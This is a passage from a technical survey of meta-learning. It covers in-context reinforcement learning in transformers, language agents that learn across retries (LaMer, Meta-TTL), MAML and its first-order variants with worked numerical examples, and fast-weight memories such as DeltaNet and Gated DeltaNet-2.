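Later agents that learn through reward can remember far more than AdA's 1,800 steps. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) mentions several, including ReLIC (2024), which handles 64,000 steps of in-context learning, and LocoFormer (2025), which applies long-context adaptation to robot locomotion.

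### What attention can compute

All these agents adapt while their weights stay fixed, so some computation inside the network must do the work of a learning algorithm. Theorists have asked whether it could be a standard one, such as *temporal-difference learning*. This algorithm estimates the value function V from single steps. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it calculates an error

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

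and moves V(s) by a fraction α of that error. If r = 1, γ = 0.5, V(s′) = 0.4 and V(s) = 0.7, the error is 0.5, and with α = 0.2 the estimate V(s) rises to 0.8.

Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show that one attention block can perform exactly this kind of update. They use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally turns matching scores into weights. The input has one column for each of n recorded steps, with the reward and the features φ of the current and next state-action pairs. A last column holds the weights w of the current value estimate. With suitable parameters, the attention score between the last column and step i equals the error δᵢ, and the value vector for that step equals αφᵢ. Attention multiplies the two and averages over the steps:

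$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{i} \delta_i\, \phi_i$$

This is SARSA, a form of temporal-difference learning for action values. Since action values indicate which action to prefer, repeated updates improve the policy. A similar construction updates a policy and a value function together.

Liang and Lai also proved that training can find these parameters if it imitates SARSA's updates, starts close enough to the solution and uses varied enough tasks. In their experiments with random tasks of nine states and four actions, training found the solution from small random weights, and the trained model closely tracked SARSA on 100 new tasks. A single head of ordinary softmax attention did not do as well.

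Xie and colleagues analyse softmax attention, but only for *policy evaluation*, which means estimating the value of each state under a fixed policy. In their construction every layer performs one round of temporal-difference updates. After L layers, and with n steps in the context, the estimate v_L is close to the true values v_π with high probability:

$$\|v_L - v_\pi\|_\infty \;\le\; (1-c)^L\, \|v_0 - v_\pi\|_\infty + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n}}$$

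The constant c lies between 0 and 1, and C depends on the certainty required. More layers shrink the first term, and a longer context shrinks the second. The proof assumes that the context includes every state and that more than a share (1 + γ)/2 of each state's attention goes to visits to that same state. For γ = 0.9 this is over 95 per cent, which is plausible for a handful of distinct states but not for camera images that never repeat exactly. Xie and colleagues also prove that their parameters minimise a reinforcement learning loss in the limit of long contexts and many layers. Training could therefore reach these parameters, although the proof doesn't show that it will.

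A third analysis, *One for All* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), concerns transfer between domains. Non-linear attention measures the similarity between states, and the transformer estimates the value of a new state from its similarity to the states in the context. The same weights can then serve very different tasks, as long as one similarity measure suits all their value functions. Results on several Meta-World tasks agree with this, but the construction leaves a constant offset in the values and again covers only policy evaluation.

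None of these three papers explains how a transformer could explore, but an older result for supervised training does address this. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), as He and colleagues summarise it, proves that transformers can carry out UCB and Thompson sampling in context. The paper studies a general setting in which one algorithm collects the data and another supplies the actions to imitate, with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as a special case. Together, these theoretical results show that attention can run known learning algorithms on small problems, but they don't identify the algorithm inside a network like AdA's.

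### Language agents that learn to retry

A language model that plays a text game or uses a website can also keep its earlier attempts in its context. But ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each attempt separately, so the model tends to settle on one way of playing and is not rewarded for exploring to gain information. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the RL² objective to this problem. Its method, LaMer, gives the model up to N attempts at the same task and stops when one succeeds.

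LaMer has two discount factors. Within episode n, the return from step t is the usual sum with discount γ_step, up to the end of the episode:

$$g_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + \gamma_{\text{step}}\, r_{n,t+1} + \gamma_{\text{step}}^2\, r_{n,t+2} + \dots$$

The full return adds the later episodes, each counted from its first step (step 0), with a second discount γ_traj for each episode of delay:

$$G_{n,t} = g_{n,t} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}\, g_{n+1,0} + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2\, g_{n+2,0} + \dots$$

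If γ_traj is 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. With higher values, an action in a failed attempt gets credit for a success that follows. Suppose success earns 1 and there are three attempts. A player who guesses blindly succeeds 30 per cent of the time on each attempt, while one who spends the first attempt investigating is certain to succeed on the second. With γ_traj = 0.6, guessing is worth 0.48 and investigating 0.6. With γ_traj = 0.3, guessing is worth 0.38 and investigating 0.3, so training would favour guessing.

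Between attempts, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do next. This text joins the context for the next attempt and replaces the gradient step an ordinary learner would take. The outer loop does use gradients, and it also trains the model to write better reflections by rewarding each one according to the result of the next attempt.

Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with its reasoning mode off. For each update, ordinary reinforcement learning used 24 separate attempts per task, and LaMer used eight trials of three attempts each, so both methods learned from the same number of attempts. LaMer took about twice as long to train because the attempts in a trial have to run one after another. The test environments were Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), MineSweeper (a logic game) and Webshop (a simulated online shop). The table gives the percentage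 of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Environment | Untrained model | Untrained model with reflections | Best ordinary reinforcement learning | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.8 / 9.8 / 12.9 | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 4.5 / 6.6 / 8.6 | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| Webshop | 1.4 / 2.1 / 2.3 | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

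After three attempts, LaMer led by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On the first attempt, it trailed by 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on Webshop, the two environments that hide information from the player. One would expect this from an agent that spends part of its first attempt gathering information, and it makes LaMer the worse choice when only one attempt is possible.

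The best value of γ_traj was 0.6 on Sokoban and Webshop, but 0.9 on MineSweeper. The reflections mattered more than the record of past attempts. LaMer solved 34.8 per cent of Sokoban tasks with only the record in its context, fewer than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and 56.4 per cent with only the reflections. The version with only the reflections also did better on all three environments than the standard one, which keeps both. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the shorter context gives the model more focused guidance.

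LaMer also kept its lead on harder versions of the games. It was 10 points ahead on Sokoban with the most boxes and 5 points ahead on MineSweeper with the most mines. A further test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with four kinds of chore in training and two held out. On the held-out chores, LaMer succeeded on 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object and putting it somewhere, against 58.1 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning, and on 50.2 per cent of tasks that involved placing two objects, against 36.0 per cent. Both kinds closely resemble the training tasks, which included heating an object and placing a single one.

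### Learning how to rewrite a prompt

LaMer's outer loop changes the model's weights, whereas *META-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) keeps all weights fixed and stores everything its outer loop learns in a piece of text. One language model, the actor, attempts the task. After each episode, a second model reads what happened and rewrites the actor's instructions. The second model follows its own instructions, the *meta-prompt*, on how to learn from an attempt.

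The outer loop searches for a better meta-prompt. It runs a full trial on a training task, has a language model review how well the rewriting worked and propose a new meta-prompt, and keeps the proposal if it does better on a set of validation tasks. The score for a trial of K episodes is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} k\, J_{\max}}$$

where J_k is the reward in episode k and J_max the highest possible reward. Later episodes count for more. In a trial of six, the last one makes up 29 per cent of the score and the first one 5 per cent.

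With Gemini 3 Flash as the actor and GPT-5 as the rewriter, Meta-TTL scored 0.414 on three text adventure games that were absent from meta-training. The best competing method scored 0.325, and the same two models with an unoptimised meta-prompt scored 0.286. Most of the improvement came from two of the games, and on the third, Zork 3, the lead over the best competitor was negligible. Meta-TTL also outscored the best competitor on unfamiliar websites, by 0.766 to 0.728, and in an unfamiliar area of customer service, by 0.583 to 0.525.

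The learned meta-prompts contain general advice on learning. Recurring instructions are to work out whether a failure happened because the actor ignored its guidance or because the guidance was wrong, to record the conditions under which a finding held, and to experiment only where a failure would do little harm. A search costs between $30 and $70 per benchmark. In a smaller comparison with Qwen3-4B as the rewriter, the search reached 0.232 on the unfamiliar games after 350 practice trials, while reinforcement learning on the rewriter's weights reached 0.174 after 1,920.

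### Adaptation without meta-training

Language models also learn from their context without any of this training. The ability appears during pretraining, which only trains them to predict the next piece of text. Laskin and colleagues distinguish learning from examples in a prompt from learning through the model's own trial and error. In 2022, large models were already known for the first, but the second was much rarer.

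The LaMer results separate the two fairly well for small models. On Sokoban, the untrained Qwen3-4B improved from 6.8 to 12.9 per cent over three plain attempts and from 6.4 to 12.1 per cent over three attempts with written reflections, so the reflections added nothing beyond the extra tries. After meta-training, the reflections made a large difference, so the ability to write and use them came mostly from the outer loop.

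Stronger models can adapt well without meta-training, but not in every setting. In the unfamiliar area of customer service, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.272 when it treated every episode as new and 0.525 when it reflected on its failures without meta-training. Meta-TTL added only 0.058 to that. On the three text games from meta-training, however, untrained reflection lowered the same model's score slightly, from 0.195 to 0.173, while Meta-TTL raised it to 0.396.

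Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise definitions and measures it is hard to judge whether such emergent abilities are genuine meta-learning. One criterion is whether the training objective scores a learner on how well it does after adapting, as meta-learning does and text prediction doesn't. But developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where noticing and correcting a mistake earns reward, and this may teach adaptation even if it isn't called meta-learning. The source of the ability can't be determined from a high score on a test such as ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with unstated rules. Identifying it requires a comparison like the one for LaMer, in which the same base model gets the same number of attempts with and without meta-training.

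## Learning a starting point for gradient descent

The agents described so far adapt while their weights stay fixed. In *model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, the inner loop changes the weights by ordinary gradient descent, and the outer loop learns only the starting weights. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the method in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, the source of the toy task with the hidden goal. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any network that learns by gradient descent.

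### The gradient of a loss after learning

Let θ be the starting weights and L_i the loss on task i. One inner step of size α gives the adapted weights

$$\phi_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then minimises the loss at φ_i, summed over tasks. Joint training, the usual alternative, minimises the loss at θ, before any adaptation. The outer loss uses fresh data, so a starting point that only helps the network memorise a few examples does not lower that loss.

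By the chain rule, the outer gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\phi_i) = \sum_i \big(I - \alpha H_i(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_i(\phi_i)$$

where I is the identity matrix and H_i, the *Hessian*, is the matrix of second derivatives of L_i. The last factor is the direction in which the adapted weights should have been different. The factor in brackets translates this into a change to the start, because moving the start also changes the inner step. With several inner steps, there is one such bracket for each step.

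A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. But the outer loop needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which one extra backward pass can compute.

### Two tasks that learn at different speeds

Suppose the model has a single weight θ and there are two tasks, each with a loss of the form ½a(θ − c)², where c is the best weight for that task. The first task has a = 1 and c = 0, and the second has a = 4 and c = 10. The inner step size is 0.2.

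The gradient is a(θ − c), so one step multiplies the distance to the best weight by 1 − 0.2a. This factor is 0.8 for the first task and 0.2 for the second. The first task learns slowly, closing a fifth of the distance in one step, and the second closes four fifths. After the step, the total loss is

$$0.32\,\theta^2 + 0.08\,(\theta - 10)^2$$

which is smallest at θ = 2. Joint training minimises 0.5θ² + 2(θ − 10)² instead, and so starts at θ = 8.

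| Method | Start | Total loss before the step | First task after the step | Second task after the step | Total after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 8 | 40 | 20.48 | 0.32 | 20.8 |
| MAML | 2 | 130 | 1.28 | 5.12 | 6.4 |

Joint training starts close to the second task's solution because the same error produces four times as much loss there. MAML instead gives the first task four times the weight of the second, because adaptation removes most of the error on the second task but little of it on the first. Its starting point performs much worse than joint training's before adaptation and much better afterwards. At θ = 8, the outer gradient is 0.8 × 6.4 from the first task plus 0.2 × (−1.6) from the second. The sum is 4.8, so gradient descent lowers θ towards 2.

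Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, prove a general version for linear regression. With many samples, joint training weights each task's solution by the task's curvature a, and MAML weights it by a(1 − αa)². Matrices replace a when the model has many parameters. If all tasks learn equally fast, the two methods give the same starting point. MAML gains most when the slow tasks have similar solutions that lie far from those of the fast tasks. If the slow tasks' solutions are widely scattered, no starting point is close to all of them. In one favourable case, where the slow tasks had a fifth of the fast tasks' curvature, joint training's avoidable loss after adaptation was about three times MAML's.

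The advantage also shrinks with more gradient steps. Ten steps from θ = 8 reduce the total loss to 0.37 without meta-learning.

A neural network's initial output may not show that its starting point is good. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) discusses tasks in which a network has to fit a sine wave of unknown height and phase from ten points. The average of all these waves is zero everywhere, so a network trained jointly on all the tasks learns to output zero. A MAML network also outputs roughly zero at first, but its internal features let it fit the right wave after a few gradient steps. In the original experiments, it could fill in half of the curve from points in the other half.

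### First-order shortcuts

*First-order MAML* leaves out the bracketed term containing the Hessian and updates the starting point directly with the gradient at φ_i. In the two-task example, it settles at θ = 5, where the loss after one step is 10, so it gets most but not all of the improvement.

The loss of accuracy is often smaller in practice. Finn and colleagues tested both versions on MiniImageNet, a benchmark in which the network must distinguish five unfamiliar kinds of object after seeing a few labelled images of each. With one image per class, full MAML reached 48.7 per cent accuracy, while the first-order version reached 48.1 per cent and ran about a third faster. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* partly attributes the small difference to networks of this type being almost linear over short distances, which makes second derivatives small.

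Reptile, which Nichol and colleagues introduced, is simpler still. It trains on one task for k ordinary steps and then moves the start a little towards the resulting weights:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\phi - \theta)$$

With k = 1, Reptile is the same as joint training. With more steps the two differ, because later steps on a quickly learned task barely change the parameters. In the two-task example, Reptile settles at about 7.3 with k = 2 and approaches 5 as k grows.

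Nichol and colleagues expanded the outer gradients of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile for small step sizes and found the same two terms in each. The first term lowers the average loss, as joint training does. The second makes gradients from different batches of the same task more similar in direction, so a step on one batch also helps on the next. With two batches per task, the ratio of the second term to the first is largest in MAML, half as large in first-order MAML and a quarter as large in Reptile.

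### Why reinforcement learning is harder

A reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own data, whereas the labelled examples in image classification don't depend on the weights. The inner step needs episodes played with the starting policy, and the outer loss needs new episodes played with the adapted one. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that this restricts the original method to policy gradients and to fresh data, so it can't reuse old episodes, which PEARL can do.

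The starting weights therefore affect the result in two ways. They are the point from which the inner step departs, and they determine which episodes that step learns from. If τ stands for the episodes before adaptation, τ′ for those after it and R for their return, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau') \Big( \big(\tfrac{\partial \phi}{\partial \theta}\big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(\tau') + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) \Big) \Big]$$

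The first term improves what the agent does with its data. The second makes early behaviour more likely if good adaptation followed it, so the agent could learn to explore. According to *MAME* (2019), the original MAML leaves out the second term, so the agent learns to adapt quickly from useful experience but not to gather it. For example, if the toy task gave a reward only near the goal and every episode in the first batch missed it, the inner gradient would be zero, and the first term would not adjust the starting point to make the agent search more widely.

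A later method, ProMP, restores the missing term. It also limits how far the policies before and after adaptation can drift in one update, as *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. Estimates of the restored term are still very noisy.

The original 2017 experiments used two simulated robots, a two-dimensional "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". In one set of tasks the robot had to run at an unknown target speed, and in another it had to run either forwards or backwards. Starting from the weights MAML had learned, both robots adapted noticeably after one gradient step and performed well after two or three. Robots given ordinary pretraining on the same tasks adapted far more slowly and sometimes did worse than robots that started from random weights.

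These results were striking at the time, but each gradient step used 20 to 40 episodes of 200 steps, or at least 4,000 steps of experience. VariBAD and RL² later adapted to similar tasks within a single episode. Gradient descent is slow to learn simple facts about a task, such as which direction to run in, but it can keep improving for as long as there is data.

### Reused features or rapid learning

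A MAML network might adapt well because its weights are ready for large, efficient changes, or because it already contains features that suit every task, so that hardly anything has to change. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations on MiniImageNet, using a network with four convolutional layers and a final layer, the *head*. The head has to change in each task because the same output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next, so the question is how much the other layers, the *body*, change.

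They first trained with MAML, then froze the body at test time so that the inner loop could change only the head, and accuracy hardly fell. When the whole network could adapt, the body's representations before and after adaptation had a similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical, while the head's similarity was below 0.5. They then removed the inner-loop updates to the body from training too, and called the result ANIL, for "almost no inner loop". Finally, they discarded the head at test time and classified each new image by its similarity to the labelled ones, which takes no gradient steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

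| What the inner loop changes | One image per class | Five images per class |
|---|---|---|
| All layers (MAML) | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| All layers in training, head only at test | 46.3 | 61.0 |
| Head only, in training and at test (ANIL) | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Head only in training, nothing at test | 48.0 | 62.2 |

In reinforcement learning, ANIL also matched MAML on the toy navigation task, did slightly better on the cheetah's target speeds, and scored 363 to MAML's 170 on the cheetah's running directions. It trained 1.7 times faster than MAML and adapted 4.1 times faster.

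The inner loop still mattered during training. When Raghu and colleagues used the same similarity test on features from ordinary classification training, accuracy with one image per class was only 39.7 per cent. Features from multi-task training without a separate head for each task scored 26.5 per cent, below the 32.9 per cent for an untrained network. MAML's outer loop produced better features than these alternatives, even though the features barely changed during adaptation.

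All MiniImageNet tasks involve everyday photographs, so one set of visual features may be enough for them. In *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?*, Miranda, Wang and Koyejo (2021) built tasks that should need different features. Each task was to imitate a randomly generated network, and the early layers of these networks varied more than the last one. On a scale where 0 means no change, the MiniImageNet representations changed by about 0.10 during adaptation. On the new tasks, the change was above 0.12 in all of the more than sixteen benchmarks, and with an unlimited supply of sine-wave tasks it was 0.44.

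This shows that MAML can change its features substantially when tasks differ enough. It is weaker evidence that the changes help, since networks that had overfitted to their training tasks also changed a lot. BOIL, which does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the head and adapting the body, provides better evidence. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the test images come from a different domain.

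Task diversity also affects whether MAML is worth using for image classification. In *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023), ordinary pretraining did marginally better on low-diversity datasets. On high-diversity datasets, MAML did better in 18 comparisons and pretraining in 6. The differences were mostly small, and MAML was harder to train.

Feature reuse can't be the whole explanation. The two-task example has only one weight and no features to reuse, yet MAML cuts the loss by two thirds just by choosing a better starting point.

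### The cost of long adaptation

To compute the outer gradient, the software has to run every inner step and then work back through all of them. Computation and memory both grow in proportion to the number of steps, because the software has to keep or recompute each step's intermediate results. MAML experiments therefore usually take only a few inner steps, and researchers have looked for ways to avoid this calculation. Implicit MAML, for instance, derives the outer gradient from the final adapted parameters instead of the steps that led to them.

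Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, keep the exact gradient but compute it more economically. Deep learning software normally uses *reverse mode*, which runs the network forwards, stores the intermediate results and then works backwards from the loss. Standard meta-learning code applies reverse mode twice, so it must also store the intermediate results of the inner backward pass. But a Hessian is symmetric, so its product with a vector v is also the rate at which the gradient changes when the weights move in the direction of v:

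$$H v = \frac{d}{d\epsilon} \nabla L(\theta + \epsilon v)\Big|_{\epsilon=0}$$

*Forward mode* can calculate this rate alongside the gradient itself, without the extra storage.

The Google DeepMind team tested the method on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and two to eight inner steps. Memory for intermediate results fell by about 75 per cent in most configurations, and the median outer update took 12 per cent less time. For models of up to 16 billion parameters, the memory saving reached 90 per cent on GPUs and about 96 per cent on Google's own chips. These tests did not measure the quality of a fully trained model. The method still has to store a copy of the weights for every inner step, so very long adaptation still takes a lot of memory.

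### Learned starting points in 2025 and 2026

Learned starting points have recently been used in language models that keep learning as they process text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to take a gradient step after every thousand or so tokens (pieces of text), which stores information from the text in some of their weights. The outer loop treats each training text as a task and learns the starting weights that give the best predictions over the whole text, including predictions made after updates. The inner loop learns from a single sequence rather than the small dataset used in MAML.

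Tandon and colleagues isolated the value of the learned start in a small experiment. They removed attention from a transformer, so that it could remember earlier text only through its weight updates. The updates barely helped when the initial weights came from ordinary training, but with meta-learned initial weights the model predicted almost as well as one with full attention. Features alone aren't enough here, because the model has to change its weights to remember anything.

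The full-size model attended only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. At a context of 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a full-attention transformer and processed the context 2.7 times faster, but it was far worse at retrieving exact details from early in the text. At 8,000 tokens, the length used for most pretraining, it trained 3.4 times slower than an ordinary transformer. Tandon and colleagues call this slowdown a significant limitation and suggest starting from an ordinary pretrained model to reduce it.

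Other uses are smaller or more specialised. *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025) adds first-order MAML to the pretraining of language models with 11 to 570 million parameters. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a starting point for reward models, which predict what a user will like, so that they can be adapted to a new user with a few examples. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) meta-learns weights that let the model learn from several attempts at a problem before it writes its final answer.

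There seems to be no public evidence that any deployed large-scale system starts from weights trained this way. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026) write in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* that many methods for learning during use need models trained for the purpose, which is a practical obstacle to using these methods with released models. Their method works with ordinary pretrained models, and it raised the score of one such model, with 8 billion parameters, by 5.6 points on a test of questions about long documents.

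*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines meta-learning more broadly, to include all pretraining followed by fine-tuning. By that definition, every large language model has a learned starting point, though pretraining is closer to joint training than to MAML.

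## Fast weights: memory stored in a network's connections

*Fast weights* are connection strengths that the network rewrites at every step, following a rule learned by the outer loop, so the connections themselves serve as short-term memory. They lie between the memory of a recurrent agent and the gradient steps of MAML. They can hold more than a hidden state of similar width. A matrix connecting 128 units to 128 others stores 16,384 numbers, compared with 128 for a vector with 128 entries.

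### A slow network that programs a fast one

In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a slow network with a fast one. Gradient descent trains the slow network's weights, which then stay fixed. At each step the slow network reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of the fast network, which computes the answer. Other researchers had already suggested connections that change at two speeds, but according to *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021), no earlier network had learned by gradient descent how to make the fast changes.

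A slow network can't easily output 16,384 separate changes at every step. Schmidhuber's solution was to output just two vectors, now known as a key k and a value v, and to add their *outer product* to the fast weights:

$$W \leftarrow W + v k^\top$$

The entry in row i and column j changes by v_i times k_j, so 256 numbers determine all 16,384 changes. The key k acts as an address for the value v, which is the stored content. To read the memory, the network multiplies W by a query q. The result is a mixture of the stored values, weighted toward those whose keys resemble q.

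A recurrent version followed in 1993. In 2016, Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues returned to the idea, using a recurrent network's hidden state as both key and value. Irie and Gershman (2025) point out in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* that the 2016 work already contained the derivation connecting fast weights to attention.

### Attention without the softmax

In a transformer, the softmax function turns the matching scores between query and keys into weights that add up to 1. If the transformer used the raw scores as weights instead, its output at step t would be

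$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i \,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big)\, q_t = W_t\, q_t$$

The two sums differ only in where the brackets are. In the first, the network compares the query with each stored key. In the second, it adds up the outer products before applying the query, and their sum is Schmidhuber's fast-weight matrix. Linear attention is therefore the same computation as additive fast weights.

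The matrix is the same size after ten million steps as after ten, whereas the context of an ordinary transformer grows with each step. Each new step takes the same amount of computation. Practical linear transformers, which date from 2020, also pass keys and queries through a simple function that keeps the scores positive.

Attention is less selective without the softmax. If two keys score 5 and 3, the softmax gives the first value 88 per cent of the weight, while weighting the values in proportion to their raw scores gives it 63 per cent. Irie and Gershman explain that a transformer without the softmax gains nothing from keeping a growing list of keys and values, because a single matrix of fixed size can replace it.

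### Correcting what the memory holds

Additive fast weights can't replace an old value. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers and the memory starts empty, so W is a row of two zeros. Writing 3 at key (1, 0) turns W into (3, 0), and reading at that key returns 3. Writing 5 at the same key then turns W into (8, 0), so reading returns 8 instead of 5.

The *delta rule* first reads what the memory returns at the key and then writes only the difference:

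$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(v - Wk)\,k^\top$$

In the example, the memory returns 3, which differs from the new value, 5, by 2. With β = 1, the new W is (5, 0), which returns 5. The slow network sets β at each step. When the key has length 1, the updated memory returns (1 − β) times the old value plus β times the new one, so β = 0.5 would give 4.

Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this rule in 1960 as a way to train networks. It is a step of gradient descent on the squared error of the memory at key k, ½‖Wk − v‖². The gradient of this error with respect to W is (Wk − v)kᵀ, and subtracting β times the gradient gives the update above. Schlag and colleagues moved the rule inside the network, where it runs on every input, and called the architecture DeltaNet. Its inner loop trains the fast weights by gradient descent, and its outer loop learns which keys, values and learning rates to use.

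The additive rule is also a gradient step, but on the loss −vᵀWk. That loss has no minimum, so writing the same value again always pushes the output further in the same direction. Irie and Gershman relate these inner losses to *mesa-optimisation*, an AI safety term for when a trained model itself optimises some objective. The form of DeltaNet's inner objective is known because its designers chose the update rule.

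In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) had networks read short programs line by line and predict their results. This test shows how much correction matters because programs keep assigning new values to old variables. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The LSTM (long short-term memory) is the standard recurrent network, and the Recurrent Delta Net is a DeltaNet whose slow network also receives the fast network's previous output.

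| Network | Three variables | Five variables |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 99.0 | 93.2 |
| Transformer | 71.8 | 35.4 |
| Linear transformer (additive) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeltaNet | 90.7 | 61.4 |
| Recurrent Delta Net | 92.6 | 76.3 |

With five variables, the results of the two delta-rule networks varied by almost 20 points between training runs, so it is uncertain which did better, but the additive memory clearly failed. The delta rule's advantage was smaller in ordinary language modelling, where it closed about three quarters of the gap between the linear transformer and the standard transformer.

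### Interference and capacity

The delta rule corrects the memory at one key, but it can change what the memory returns at others. In the example, W is now (5, 0). Suppose the network next writes 10 at key (0.6, 0.8). The memory currently returns 0.6 × 5 = 3 there, so the difference is 7, and the new W is (5, 0) + 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9.2, 5.6). Reading at the new key now gives 10, but reading at the first key gives 9.2 instead of 5.

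| After writing | Additive: first key | Additive: second key | Delta rule: first key | Delta rule: second key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 at (1, 0) | 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 5 at (1, 0) | 8 | 4.8 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 at (0.6, 0.8) | 14 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 10 |

The drift of 4.2 is the size of the correction, 7, times the overlap between the keys, 0.6. A second key of (0, 1) would have had no overlap with the first, so the value stored under the first key would not have changed. But keys with two entries allow only two directions that don't overlap, and keys with 128 entries allow only 128. Schlag and colleagues conclude that a linear transformer can run out of memory capacity once its input has more steps than its keys have dimensions.

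Two overlapping keys can still share the memory if the network writes their values repeatedly. The weights W = (5, 8.75) return the right value for both keys, and each further round of corrections reduces the remaining error to 36 per cent of its previous size. With a third key, there would generally be no exact solution. A network that processes a long text also encounters most facts only once, so it has to select which to keep.

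### Forgetting, erasing and writing

The simplest way to make room is to let old content fade. Mamba-2, a widely used design, multiplies the whole memory by a factor α between 0 and 1 before each write. With α = 0.99, 37 per cent of an old value remains after 100 steps and almost nothing after 1,000. The slow network sets α at each step, so it can keep the memory through an unimportant passage and clear it when the subject changes.

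Later designs combine fading with the delta rule. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) traces their development. In the table below, D holds a separate fading factor for each entry of the key, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Design | New fast weights |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | W + vkᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | αW + vkᵀ |
| DeltaNet | W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | αW + β(v − αWk)kᵀ |
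| Kimi Delta Attention | WD + β(v − WDk)kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | WD + (w⊙v − WD(b⊙k))kᵀ |

Before Gated DeltaNet-2, a single number β set both how much old content to remove and how much new content to add. If the memory holds 5 at some key and the new value is 10, β = 0.5 removes half of the 5 and adds half of the 10, leaving 7.5. Gated DeltaNet-2 replaces β with an erase gate b and a write gate w. With b = 1 and w = 0.5, the result is 5, all of it from the new value. With b = 1 and w = 0, the network clears the entry without storing anything. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that the rule reduces to Kimi Delta Attention when both gates equal β.

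Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA compared these rules in language models with 1.3 billion parameters and memories of the same size. One of their tests hides a fact (the "needle") among similar-looking decoys in a text of 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet-2 found it 37.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet. Most of the improvement came from the erase gate. But when the needle was a long random identifier in a text of the same length, the older Gated DeltaNet scored 60.6 per cent and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 31.8 per cent.

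They also trained a version that kept both gates but added values without first subtracting what the memory returned. It predicted ordinary text nearly as well, but its accuracy on 2,000-token texts with random identifiers was 72.1 per cent, compared with 89.8 per cent with the subtraction. So reading before writing helps mainly when many items share the same memory.

All the delta rules in the table can still remove content only near the key they are writing to. For example, a network writing at (1, 0) can't target an outdated fact stored at (0.6, 0.8). *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (2026) therefore uses a separate address for erasing. *The Query Knows What to Forget* (2026) keeps a single update but adds a second erase direction at right angles to the key.

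### A memory that is itself a small network

In *test-time training*, the memory is a small network f with its own parameters M. At each step the layer trains this network to output the value when it receives the key, and then reads it with the query:

$$M \leftarrow M - \eta\, \nabla_M\, \tfrac{1}{2}\, \| f_M(k) - v \|^2, \qquad y = f_M(q)$$

If f is a single matrix, this is the delta rule with learning rate η. A two-layer network can represent more complicated relations between keys and values, but every step then requires a forward and backward pass through it.

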